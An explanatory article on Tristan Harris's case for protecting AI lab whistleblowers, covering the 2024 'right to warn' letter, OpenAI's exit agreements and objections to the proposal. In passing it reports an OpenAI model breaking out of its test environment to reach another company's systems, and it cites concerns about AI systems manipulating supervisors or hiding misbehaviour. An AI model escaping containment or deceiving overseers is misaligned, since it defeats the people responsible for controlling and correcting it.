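# Tristan Harris on AI lab whistleblowers and the "right to warn"

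## The 2024 letter and the OpenAI exit agreements behind it

Tristan Harris is an American critic of the technology industry who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and co-hosts the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. He argues that people inside AI companies should be able to warn the public about what they see there without losing their money or careers.

That claim is called the "right to warn", after *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024. Harris was not one of them. The signatories were insiders, meaning current or former staff or contractors who know things about an AI company that the public does not. Their employers were frontier AI companies, or labs, the few firms that build the most capable models. The letter appeared less than three weeks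 after a public dispute over the exit agreements that OpenAI gave departing staff to sign, and several of its demands correspond closely to particular clauses in those agreements.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a promise not to reveal a company's non-public information. NDAs are standard at technology companies, which want to keep their designs and plans from competitors. A researcher under an NDA cannot publish the safety tests of an unreleased model but can still call the company reckless, provided the criticism rests on facts that are already public.

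A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even using only public facts. If a lab publishes a model's test results and a former employee writes in a newspaper that the tests were too weak, the article reveals no secret and doesn't break a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but it would break a non-disparagement agreement. If the former employee stays silent to comply, the public loses the opinion of someone unusually well placed to interpret the results, and can't tell whether that person has no criticism or has promised not to voice it.

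The difference between what the two contracts cover matters for judging what OpenAI later gave up. A former employee explained it in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl. An NDA already covers criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information. In the commenter's experience, confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power (less collaboration, trouble for one's colleagues) discouraged criticism more than the fear of a financial penalty did. That is one person's account, but the legal point holds generally.

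### The exit papers

In mid-May 2024 two senior OpenAI researchers resigned: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led the team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned." Former colleagues said almost nothing, and on 17 May Piper (2024) reported a reason for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, an article for Vox. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Those who signed promised not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the shares or share-like units they had already earned, which at a start-up can be worth far more than salary.

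The agreement, excerpted in the LessWrong post, prohibited "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party if they were made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A signer who broke it was liable for all damages the company might incur. The most unusual part was that employees had to stay silent to keep equity they had already earned. Exit agreements commonly offer severance pay, which the employee would not otherwise have, but under OpenAI's agreement the employee "will retain all equity Units" that had already vested.

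Piper followed up in Vox on 22 May with leaked documents showing how the company applied the pressure. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and when people asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives reminded them that their equity was at stake. A separation letter gave the recipient 60 days to sign a release of claims "in order to retain such Units". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

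After one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company threatened instead, in new papers, to shut him out of future tender offers. These were occasional sales that OpenAI arranged and whose terms it controlled. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer. Someone barred from every tender offer would still own the units but could do very little with them. The company could therefore truthfully deny having taken anyone's equity while the threat to that equity remained real.

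### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

OpenAI took about a week to back down. After Piper's first article, a spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone did not sign an exit agreement. People close to the company told Piper that this changed the policy as they had understood it. The spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity but wrote that he had not known about it. The leaked documents cast doubt on that claim, because his signature is on incorporation papers of April 2023 that gave the company wide power over former employees' units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

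On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

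So the mutual agreements stayed in force. In August a spokesperson told the Press Herald that the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees" (*Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). That was too broad, because Kwon's letter to senators at the end of July had kept the exception for mutual agreements (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, 2024).

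Confidentiality obligations also remained in force and, given the overlap described above, were the larger remaining restriction. A former employee could now say that OpenAI's published safety work was poor, but could not use an internal test result to prove it. In July, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, about the confidentiality terms as well. According to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024), the complaint alleged that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies allowed reports to any government agency.

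Tender offers were the third unresolved issue. The company said in May that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not commit to this. In July, five U.S. senators asked it to give up any power to exclude critics from these sales. OpenAI repeated in its reply that it did not cancel vested equity, but it did not settle whether it could exclude critics from the sales.

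It is harder to say how many people the release reached. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. Secrecy partly explains the low count. One former employee got an email lifting the non-disparagement clause, but the clause keeping the agreement secret still applied, so they had to ask for permission to mention the release. Piper told doubters in the comments that she had heard from many people whom OpenAI had released and from nobody it had refused. She said those who left before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking. Her evidence seems better than the count of public statements, since most people have no reason to announce a release. She thought the mutual agreements covered Sutskever and probably the OpenAI alumni who lead Anthropic.

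### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Much of this came out because Daniel Kokotajlo had not signed an exit agreement. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should spend more of its effort on safety. He saw little change and quit in April 2024. He later told the New York Times, in an article the NZ Herald republished in June 2024, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. The difference is unsurprising because units in a private company have no market price, and Kokotajlo himself called the value unclear.

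In a LessWrong discussion under *simeon_c's Shortform*, he wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. With the equity at $1.7 million, the family had about $2 million in all and would have had about $300,000 left without it.

Signing would have protected the money. On a plain reading, it would also have barred him from making the statement he became known for, that he left after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a human can). That statement is an opinion that reveals no trade secrets or test results, so a non-disparagement agreement would forbid it even though an NDA would not. He pointed out in the same discussion that, even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. He kept the right to criticise OpenAI at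 a cost of perhaps $1.7 million, and admitted that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises lab employees, reports in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's first article. The promise of 23 May covered people who had not signed, and simeon_c wrote the next day that OpenAI had given back his units. He had refused to sign expecting to lose everything that had vested. Press coverage rescued him, since no statute clearly protected him.

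### The letter of 4 June 2024

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Five of these had left OpenAI: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler and William Saunders, whom Harris later interviewed. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. No one then working at OpenAI signed by name, which Kokotajlo attributed to fear of retaliation (punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal or the withholding of pay or equity). Hilton had been under one of the exit agreements until shortly before the letter. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the Harvard law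 professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

The signatories argued that AI companies hold non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the various risks are. They wrote that the companies had "only weak obligations" to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and that financial incentives pushed the companies to avoid oversight. Until governments can oversee the labs effectively, they argued, employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account, but confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking to anyone except the companies.

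The signatories argued that whistleblower law did not fill the gap, because it centres on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. This was a fair description of American law at the time. Whether a report is a protected disclosure, meaning that the law forbids retaliation for it, depends on what the person reports and to whom. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, notes that existing protections generally cover only employees who report violations of law. Sayidali and colleagues add that a federal statute protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. They give the recent case of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during cybersecurity tests and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body might well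 have had no legal protection. Later bills and one Californian law are meant to close this gap.

The letter asked companies to commit to four voluntary principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", or retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is well chosen because it covers both cancelling someone's units and locking that person out of tender offers, and OpenAI had not renounced its power to do the latter. The principle is narrower than a general ban on non-disparagement agreements, since a company could still forbid complaints about other matters, such as pay.

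The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Presumably, employees should be able to check the anonymity themselves. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the letter by pointing to an anonymous integrity hotline. A company hotline might reach the board, but the signatories also wanted a route to people outside the company.

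The third adds the public to that list of audiences. A company would support a culture of open criticism and let its people raise risk-related concerns publicly, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". An engineer could tell a newspaper that a lab had rushed its safety testing, but could not hand over the model's design. This would loosen the usual NDA considerably, because much of what NDAs cover, such as an internal quarrel about a launch date, is confidential but not a trade secret.

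The fourth principle goes furthest. Under it, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories add that insiders should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, meaning one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. If it fails, they may go public but should still avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. If no such process exists, they may go public immediately. A company that wants to hear its employees' concerns first therefore has to build the channel described in the second principle. The letter doesn't define when a process is adequate or has failed, so insiders would have to judge that alone, and their employer might disagree.

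## Harris's case for protecting insiders, and his interview with William Saunders

The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote about contracts that bound them personally. Harris came to AI from outside the labs, and he wants insiders protected mainly because he thinks the public cannot judge the risks of AI without hearing from the people who build it.

### From Google to the January 2023 calls

Harris was once an insider at Google, which bought his start-up and put him on the Gmail team. He told Steven Bartlett in a podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), that an engineer had casually suggested making phones buzz for every new email. Harris thought this would intrude on the dinners and dates of billions of people. In 2013 he made a slide deck of more than 130 pages, asking the company to take responsibility for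 what its products did to people's attention, and sent it to about 50 friends for comments. The next day more than 130 people had it open at once, and later that day about 500 did. He had been nervous about how the company would react, but Google kept him on and let him become a design ethicist.

Harris did not suffer retaliation for warning his colleagues. His career improved, but he was disappointed by what followed. He says it was already obvious to him in 2013 that companies paid for attention would end up with addicted, lonely and polarised users, and he compares the years that followed to a "slow motion train wreck". Hundreds of colleagues had read his warning, and many had written to agree with it, but the incentive to hold people's attention remained.

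That may be why he wants insiders to reach the public and not only their managers, although his later experience suggests that reaching the public may not be enough. *The Social Dilemma*, the 2020 Netflix documentary built around him, reached over 100 million people, but social media companies still compete for attention. Harris told Bartlett that "we weren't ready" at the time to direct the film's audience towards concrete measures.

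Harris's interest in AI began with a warning from other insiders. In March 2026, he said on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, that people inside AI labs had called him and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, in January 2023. The callers said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would soon bring a big jump in capabilities. They said the race between the labs was out of control and asked Harris to "wake up all the institutions in Washington". He had not been following AI closely, and asked why the people who had worked on AI safety for years did not have the problem under control. He said there, and again on the podcast Talk Easy, that it felt like a call from Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

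Harris and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people and turned what they learned into a presentation, *The AI Dilemma*. They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco to contacts in national security and the media. They also shifted their whole organisation's focus to AI.

Harris named neither the callers nor their employers in these interviews. Outsiders can confirm that GPT-4 appeared soon afterwards, but not what the callers told him about the state of the race. The callers had reason to stay anonymous, since an NDA would normally forbid employees to discuss an unreleased model with outsiders. Insiders can already get a warning out if they happen to know someone prominent, as these callers did. But an official in Washington who heard the warning from Harris could not question the person who had seen the model and had to trust Harris's judgement of unnamed sources, whereas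 a protected insider could have briefed the official directly.

### The argument

Harris starts with competition, arguing that the labs' leaders believe whoever builds AGI first will gain such a large economic and military advantage that every downside looks small in comparison. A lab that spends three more months on safety tests delays only itself, and its rivals use the time to catch up. In *The Narrow Path* (2025), the edited text of a TED talk he gave that April, Harris said that competitive pressures "reward taking as many shortcuts as possible".

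This can happen even if everyone involved means well. Asked about Altman, Harris told Bartlett that he thinks the people running the labs all care about humanity on some level. He also said that Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI because they thought Google could not be trusted with safety, and that Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic because he thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Each new lab set out to be safer than the last, but it also added to the competition.

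A lab's employees will usually see shortcuts before anyone else, because most shortcuts are things left undone. If a manager cancels a test or moves a launch forward, or a security hole goes unfixed, the chatbot looks the same to its users. Outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot tell which tests the company skipped. Former OpenAI employees have alleged, for instance, that the company deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of internal safety procedures that users there had no way of knowing about.

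Harris told Bartlett that in the AI industry, "there's a different conversation happening publicly than the one that's happening privately." He said company leaders talk publicly about curing cancer. But he also said that a co-founder of one of the most powerful companies was asked in private to imagine a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia, and replied that he would "clearly accelerate".

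This is the weakest evidence in Harris's case, because the remark is anonymous and he did not make clear whether he heard it from the co-founder himself. Bartlett said that a friend had told him almost the same thing about the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company, but the two men may well have heard about the same conversation by different routes. Harris also mentioned that Musk had given the same number publicly, to the podcaster Joe Rogan. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that AI companies themselves had acknowledged serious risks from the technology. The companies are open about the general idea that AI might be catastrophic, but outsiders lack details, such as how a given model did on a given test and who decided to release it anyway. Harris's argument is stronger if it relies on private conversations about those details.

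Insiders also have a financial reason to keep the details to themselves. Harris told Bartlett that insiders who "told the world the truth" would lose all their stock options, which were "going up every day". (He uses "stock options" loosely for the equity that lab employees hold.) If an employee's stake grows from $1 million to $3 million in a year, speaking out would cost three times as much, even though what the employee knows may be no less alarming. Employees at the labs doing best in the race would therefore have the most to lose.

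In the TED talk Harris went further and said that whistleblowers "forfeit millions of dollars of stock options" to warn the public. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI backed down in the best-known case, Kokotajlo's, so "risked" would have been more accurate there. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

Harris's conclusion is about consent. He objects to "six people" making a decision "on behalf of 8 billion people", and he thinks they get away with it because most people do not know what is going on. On this view, insiders who speak out give the public information it cannot get any other way. Fairness to employees is also a reason to protect them, but a researcher's financial loss would be a weak argument for changing the law if the public did not need the warning.

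The argument also depends on people acting on a danger once they know about it. Harris often cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals once the science was clear. Bartlett answered with climate change, where decades of public warnings have not been enough because economic incentives discourage action. Harris largely conceded the point. He said that the closer a technology is to the centre of an economy, the harder it is to reach agreement on it, and that AI will be the hardest case yet. Better information from inside the labs may be necessary but far from sufficient for the change he wants.

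In a November 2025 interview, while explaining why employers will come to prefer AI to human staff, Harris said that an AI "doesn't complain, doesn't whistleblow". He was talking about the whole economy, but the point applies to the labs first. In the same interview, he said AI already writes 70 to 90% of the code at AI labs. A right to warn protects only people, so it would be less useful if AI also took over more of the research and left fewer people in a position to notice a shortcut.

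### William Saunders

On 7 June 2024, three days after the letter appeared, Harris and Raskin released an episode of *Your Undivided Attention* with William Saunders, a signatory and research engineer who had left OpenAI in February. According to the show notes, *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (Center for Humane Technology, 2024), he described what he had seen at the company that compelled him to leave and then to sign.

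The notes also describe the letter as accusing the leading companies of "prioritizing profits over safety". That phrase is the Center for Humane Technology's, and it is stronger than the letter's wording. The signatories wrote only that the companies have financial incentives to avoid oversight, not that they had acted on them. For further reading, the Center recommended Saunders's essay on the letter and Piper's investigation of the OpenAI exit papers.

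Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI, first on its alignment team and then on Superalignment, the team that Sutskever and Leike led. He too thought of the atomic bomb, writing in *Principles for the AGI Race* that while working at OpenAI he sometimes dreamed about what would have happened if he had been a nuclear physicist.

On 17 September 2024, Saunders described what he had seen to a Senate subcommittee that had invited AI insiders to give their views. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) draws partly on public information. OpenAI had announced a new system, o1, a few days earlier. Saunders had trained for years at school for an international computer science competition, and he noted that OpenAI's systems had just gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own. He thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as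 three years. He also pointed out that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and warned that developers who did not test rigorously might miss such abilities.

Saunders's more valuable evidence is what he could only have learned as an employee. He testified that for long periods OpenAI's systems had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. At the time, OpenAI was telling the public that it took security seriously. Outsiders could not have tested that statement by using ChatGPT, and a foreign intelligence service that found the weakness would have been unlikely to reveal it. This illustrates Harris's argument far better than the anecdote about the co-founder, because it is specific and comes from a named person who was there. However, Saunders gave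 no dates for the vulnerabilities and did not say whether OpenAI had since fixed them.

Saunders was less sweeping about testing than Harris tends to be. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He said the Superalignment team had to work out as it went along how to handle systems that might manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after release, and that its leaders and many of its researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He expected OpenAI to reply that it was improving, but doubted that it would be ready in time. He told the senators that he resigned because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

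Like Harris, Saunders blamed incentives that apply to the whole industry, but his requests were more practical. He told senators that if they wanted insiders to report problems, they had to make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection for those who used it. The contact matters because an employee who has full legal protection but doesn't know whom to call may still say nothing, or may call someone like Harris. Saunders also wanted outside organisations to test models before and after release and share the results, and he supported the independent oversight body that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. His testimony doesn't mention equity, but the letter he attached to it does.

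Over the summer of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, spoke to three people who had left OpenAI since the board briefly dismissed Altman the previous November. Marcus reported in *Scoop* that they consistently described broken promises and lost faith in Altman, but almost all of it was off the record. Only Saunders agreed to be quoted, in Marcus's words "despite economic and legal pressure". Saunders hoped that outside pressure could make OpenAI change, according to Business Insider's *He quit OpenAI, branding it reckless* (2024).

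### What Harris proposes

In the TED talk, Harris described two ways AI could go wrong. If everyone gets powerful AI with no matching responsibility, the probable result is what he calls chaos, with more fraud, hacking and misuse of biology. If a few companies or a state keep it to themselves, the result is what he calls "dystopia", meaning extreme concentrations of wealth and power. His remedies for dystopia included campaigning against mass surveillance and strengthening whistleblower protection "so AI insiders don't have to forfeit their safety and security" to report unacceptable risks.

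It belongs there because the public depends more on insiders when fewer organisations control a technology. It also explains why he does not treat secrecy as a safety measure. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies might keep it from criminals, but outsiders would have little idea what those companies were doing. The additional resources below the published text include a link to the Right to Warn site, with the description "a framework for whistleblower protections in AI that are urgently needed".

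Harris went into more detail with Bartlett in November 2025. The published transcript often swaps the two men's names, but the relevant passage appears under Harris's name and continues his argument. He asked for mandatory safety testing, which he said companies were not then required to do, and for common safety standards across companies. He also wanted common transparency measures so that the public and the leading governments would know what was happening inside the labs, especially before AI systems can improve themselves without human researchers. Governments that needed to negotiate treaties would then "have the information that they need". He then asked for stronger whistleblower protections, in particular "ways of sharing that information that don't risk losing their stock options".

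Harris connects the treaties to transparency, not directly to whistleblowers, but transparency and whistleblower protection depend on each other. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no lab would train a certain kind of system without notifying both governments. Each would rely on reports from the other's companies, and a company in a race has a reason to leave things out. An engineer who knows that a report is false can say so, if it is safe to. If labs don't have to report anything, the same engineer has no official statement to contradict and can only say that something seems wrong.

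Harris's proposal is thin as a design for a law. He talks about the money, but not about which information an insider may disclose, who should receive it, or what happens to a confidentiality agreement when someone discloses it. An employee might keep all their shares and still face a lawsuit for breach of contract. The letter he recommends covers most of this, including the order in which insiders should try the available channels, so it is probably fair to read his proposal as an endorsement of the letter's approach. He did not go through its four principles in either appearance.

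### The Center for Humane Technology

His organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, has been more specific about legislation. In June 2025 the Center and 21 other groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's labour committee in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill to bar retaliation against AI insiders that Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced the month before. The other signatories included the National Whistleblower Center and AI policy groups such as Encode AI. The groups argued that employees tend to warn about dangerous technology before regulators do, often when the conduct is not yet illegal. The Center also published its own statement supporting the bill and linked to it in the notes to its episode *Daniel Kokotajlo Forecasts the End of Human Dominance*, on which Kokotajlo was the guest.

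*The AI Roadmap*, a 2026 policy report from the Center for Humane Technology, makes safety and transparency the first of its seven principles. Its summary accuses AI companies of cutting corners on safety testing and says that they "incentivize silence among employees who could raise concerns". As a result, it says, companies hold most of the knowledge about AI and its risks, while regulators and the public are "left in the dark". This is Harris's argument without the anecdotes, and it is better without them, although the summary presents the silencing of employees as a general practice without naming a company or a contract. The report proposes independent oversight and rigorous testing like that in aviation and medicine.

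Camille Carlton and Pete Furlong, of the Center for Humane Technology's policy staff, explained the report in the podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. Carlton said that AI companies "can't grade their own homework". Furlong wanted whistleblower protections, safety tests before release, and outside audits, and cited Grassley's bill as a sign of momentum. When the host asked which one change mattered most, Furlong chose clear accountability for the harm that AI products cause.

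Harris spoke only in the introduction to that episode and did not mention whistleblowers. He praised employees who threaten to resign because they object to the use of AI for mass surveillance or think their company is not working safely. Employees can make such a threat without disclosing anything, so confidentiality agreements do not prevent it. However, it works only for people whose departure would hurt the company, and the public may never learn what the dispute was about.

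## Objections to a right to warn, and how its supporters differ

Harris assumes the public would be safer if insiders could speak freely. One of the sharpest critics of the 2024 letter, who worked at OpenAI and cared about the same risks, thought the signatories' demands could make the labs less safe.

### Secrecy and trust

Joshua Achiam criticised the right to warn in posts to the signatories, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #8*, a June 2024 edition of his newsletter. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protection has to exist in some form, but he objected to the release of confidential information, which he said could be "outright dangerous". He thought the signatories wanted to give safety staff "carte blanche" to release it on their own judgement. He would have accepted a narrower demand for the right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

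He also feared that a right to warn could upset what he called a "delicate and important trust equilibrium". He wrote that lab staff had always been free to voice worries about AGI in public, with the support of lab leaders, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If they began disclosing it, colleagues on the product side would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Safety researchers can't object to a launch if they aren't in the meeting where it is discussed, so the right might leave fewer people able to notice the shortcuts it was intended to expose.

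Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought out her views on launches, knowing that she might delay them, because "they trust me to be reasonable". This answers only half of the objection, because Askell was describing concerns she raised with colleagues, and Achiam was also worried about someone who fails to persuade colleagues and later takes the concern to a newspaper.

A better reply is that OpenAI's staff were less free than Achiam suggested. Until less than two weeks before the letter, the company's standard exit papers barred departing staff from criticising it even on public facts, so confidentiality was not the only red line. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed for alleged leaking in April 2024, says the company told him he would have got only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about weak security. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers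 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune commentary by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, reports that the researchers dispute the allegation and that one of them says he was told he had lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations.

Under the signatories' fourth principle, insiders go public only if other channels have failed or no adequate one exists, so "carte blanche" overstates what they asked for. Two of them, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, said the point was to get companies to build a channel that people would use. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI would probably not build one unless it faced consequences for failing to.

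He still thought the fourth principle went too far. He believed that companies could not credibly promise not to retaliate, and that the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He preferred "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn", under which people who see a grave enough danger break the rules and take the consequences. He wanted to limit those consequences, though, and thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist such people. A duty to warn is a sensible rule for extreme cases, but few people will risk most of their savings as Kokotajlo did, and even he disclosed nothing confidential.

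### Trade secrets

The signatories' third principle lets companies protect their trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep from them. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by advocates of new legislation, points out that the results of a safety process might not be a trade secret even if the process is. An employee could then report that a model had failed a test without explaining how the company trained the model or ran the test.

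This allowance protects the company's property, but Achiam was worried about danger. A hole in a lab's security may be very useful to a thief even if it is worth nothing to a competitor. If Saunders had told a newspaper how to get around OpenAI's access controls while the holes were still open, he could have helped someone steal GPT-4. Lawyers who favour whistleblower protection share this concern. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting all disclosures could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce dangerous capabilities. A company could also get a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them.

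The lawyers propose controlling who receives the information. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Wilson and colleagues add that the main American laws protecting financial whistleblowers do not override trade secret law for someone who goes public. They also cite federal safety rules for highly hazardous chemicals, which require employers to share trade secrets with accident investigators and auditors but let employers ask for a confidentiality agreement.

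The 2016 immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Suppose a lab's own tests show that a model gives very effective help with making a biological weapon, and the lab releases it anyway. If the release is legal, an employee who sends the government technical details that include trade secrets has no immunity under the Act. Wilson and colleagues would extend the immunity to reports of significant risks to public welfare but still forbid disclosing trade secrets to the public.

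They also argue that whistleblowers have rarely harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets. In the cases they know of, the secrets were part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood tests did not work. This is somewhat reassuring, but they give no count, and past whistleblowers worked under laws that punish careless disclosure, so people might be less careful under a broader right.

A confidential government channel would meet most of the secrecy objection but leave out much of what Harris and the signatories wanted. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers made to officials or within the company, but probably not those made to the media or watchdog groups. Harris argues that the public cannot consent to risks it doesn't know about. A confidential report doesn't address that problem unless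 the agency acts on it or publishes something.

### The missing specifics

Technology journalist Casey Newton sympathized with the signatories, but on the day of the letter he asked in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* why they had offered so little detail. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times concerned Microsoft, which some employees suspected of putting an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this. Newton expected the letter to be "a Rorschach test", in which people who feared AI would see confirmation and everyone else would see another warning without evidence. He also complained that such letters fail to connect their general alarm to particular products and decisions.

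Newton himself gave the obvious reply, that the signatories' agreements may have stopped them from saying more. But insiders would write a vague letter whether they knew of serious failings they could not discuss or knew of nothing serious. Treating vagueness as proof of silencing would therefore confirm any vague accusation.

Neel Nanda, one of the signatories, said he had no current warning to give about Google DeepMind or about Anthropic, where he had worked before. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build AGI should have whistleblower protections. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, focused on promises that outsiders cannot check. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, thorough, but noted that a team given too little time to carry it out could complain only to OpenAI. Both men were asking for a procedure, which did not require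 them to make specific accusations.

Later reporting is better evidence than the letter itself. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had released an early ChatGPT model to users in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that the test ran through Bing and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the test. This is almost certainly the episode Kokotajlo complained about, so the one specific charge Newton found seems to have been largely right. Insiders did not agree on every detail, though. Former employees had also accused OpenAI itself of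 the Indian deployment, while these accounts mostly blame Microsoft.

OpenAI's testers rushed through the safety evaluations of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, in a single week despite complaints from staff, according to a newspaper report carried by the Sun Journal, which called the letter "cryptic". The employees had expected the model to pass, but were dismayed that the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. That complaint is less alarming than saying the company released something dangerous.

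So the signatories' colleagues did have specific things to say. But part of Newton's criticism still holds, because people under an NDA can still describe in general terms what safe development would look like, and he found little of that in the letter. He preferred a 165-page paper that Aschenbrenner published the same day on the path to superintelligence and its dangers. Even so, Newton concluded that insiders should be able to talk openly about what they see.

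### Whether the contracts kept people quiet

On 22 May 2024 Austin and Linch, who worked at the charitable funders Manifund and EA Funds, recorded a podcast debate about OpenAI. Austin thought critics were making "a mountain out of a molehill". He argued that former employees with something important to say would say it whatever they had signed. Everyone understood, he said, that OpenAI would lose "in the court of public opinion" if it used the contract against a true and important statement. He also doubted there was much ill intent behind the clause, since executives often take such terms from a template, as he had done with NDAs.

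Linch replied that the agreements had an obvious chilling effect, because anyone unsure about speaking would stay silent. He thought this mattered most when there was no single damning fact. If ten people have each seen a manager mislead someone once, each may think the incident too small to risk a fortune over, so nobody learns that there were ten incidents.

They were speaking before Piper published her fuller reporting on the exit papers, and neither had read the agreement. The seven-day deadlines and the threats about tender offers she described make Austin's comparison with ordinary paperwork hard to sustain. He was right that OpenAI could not defend the contract in public, and the company backed down within days. But this didn't help people who were afraid to speak until someone else had exposed the contract.

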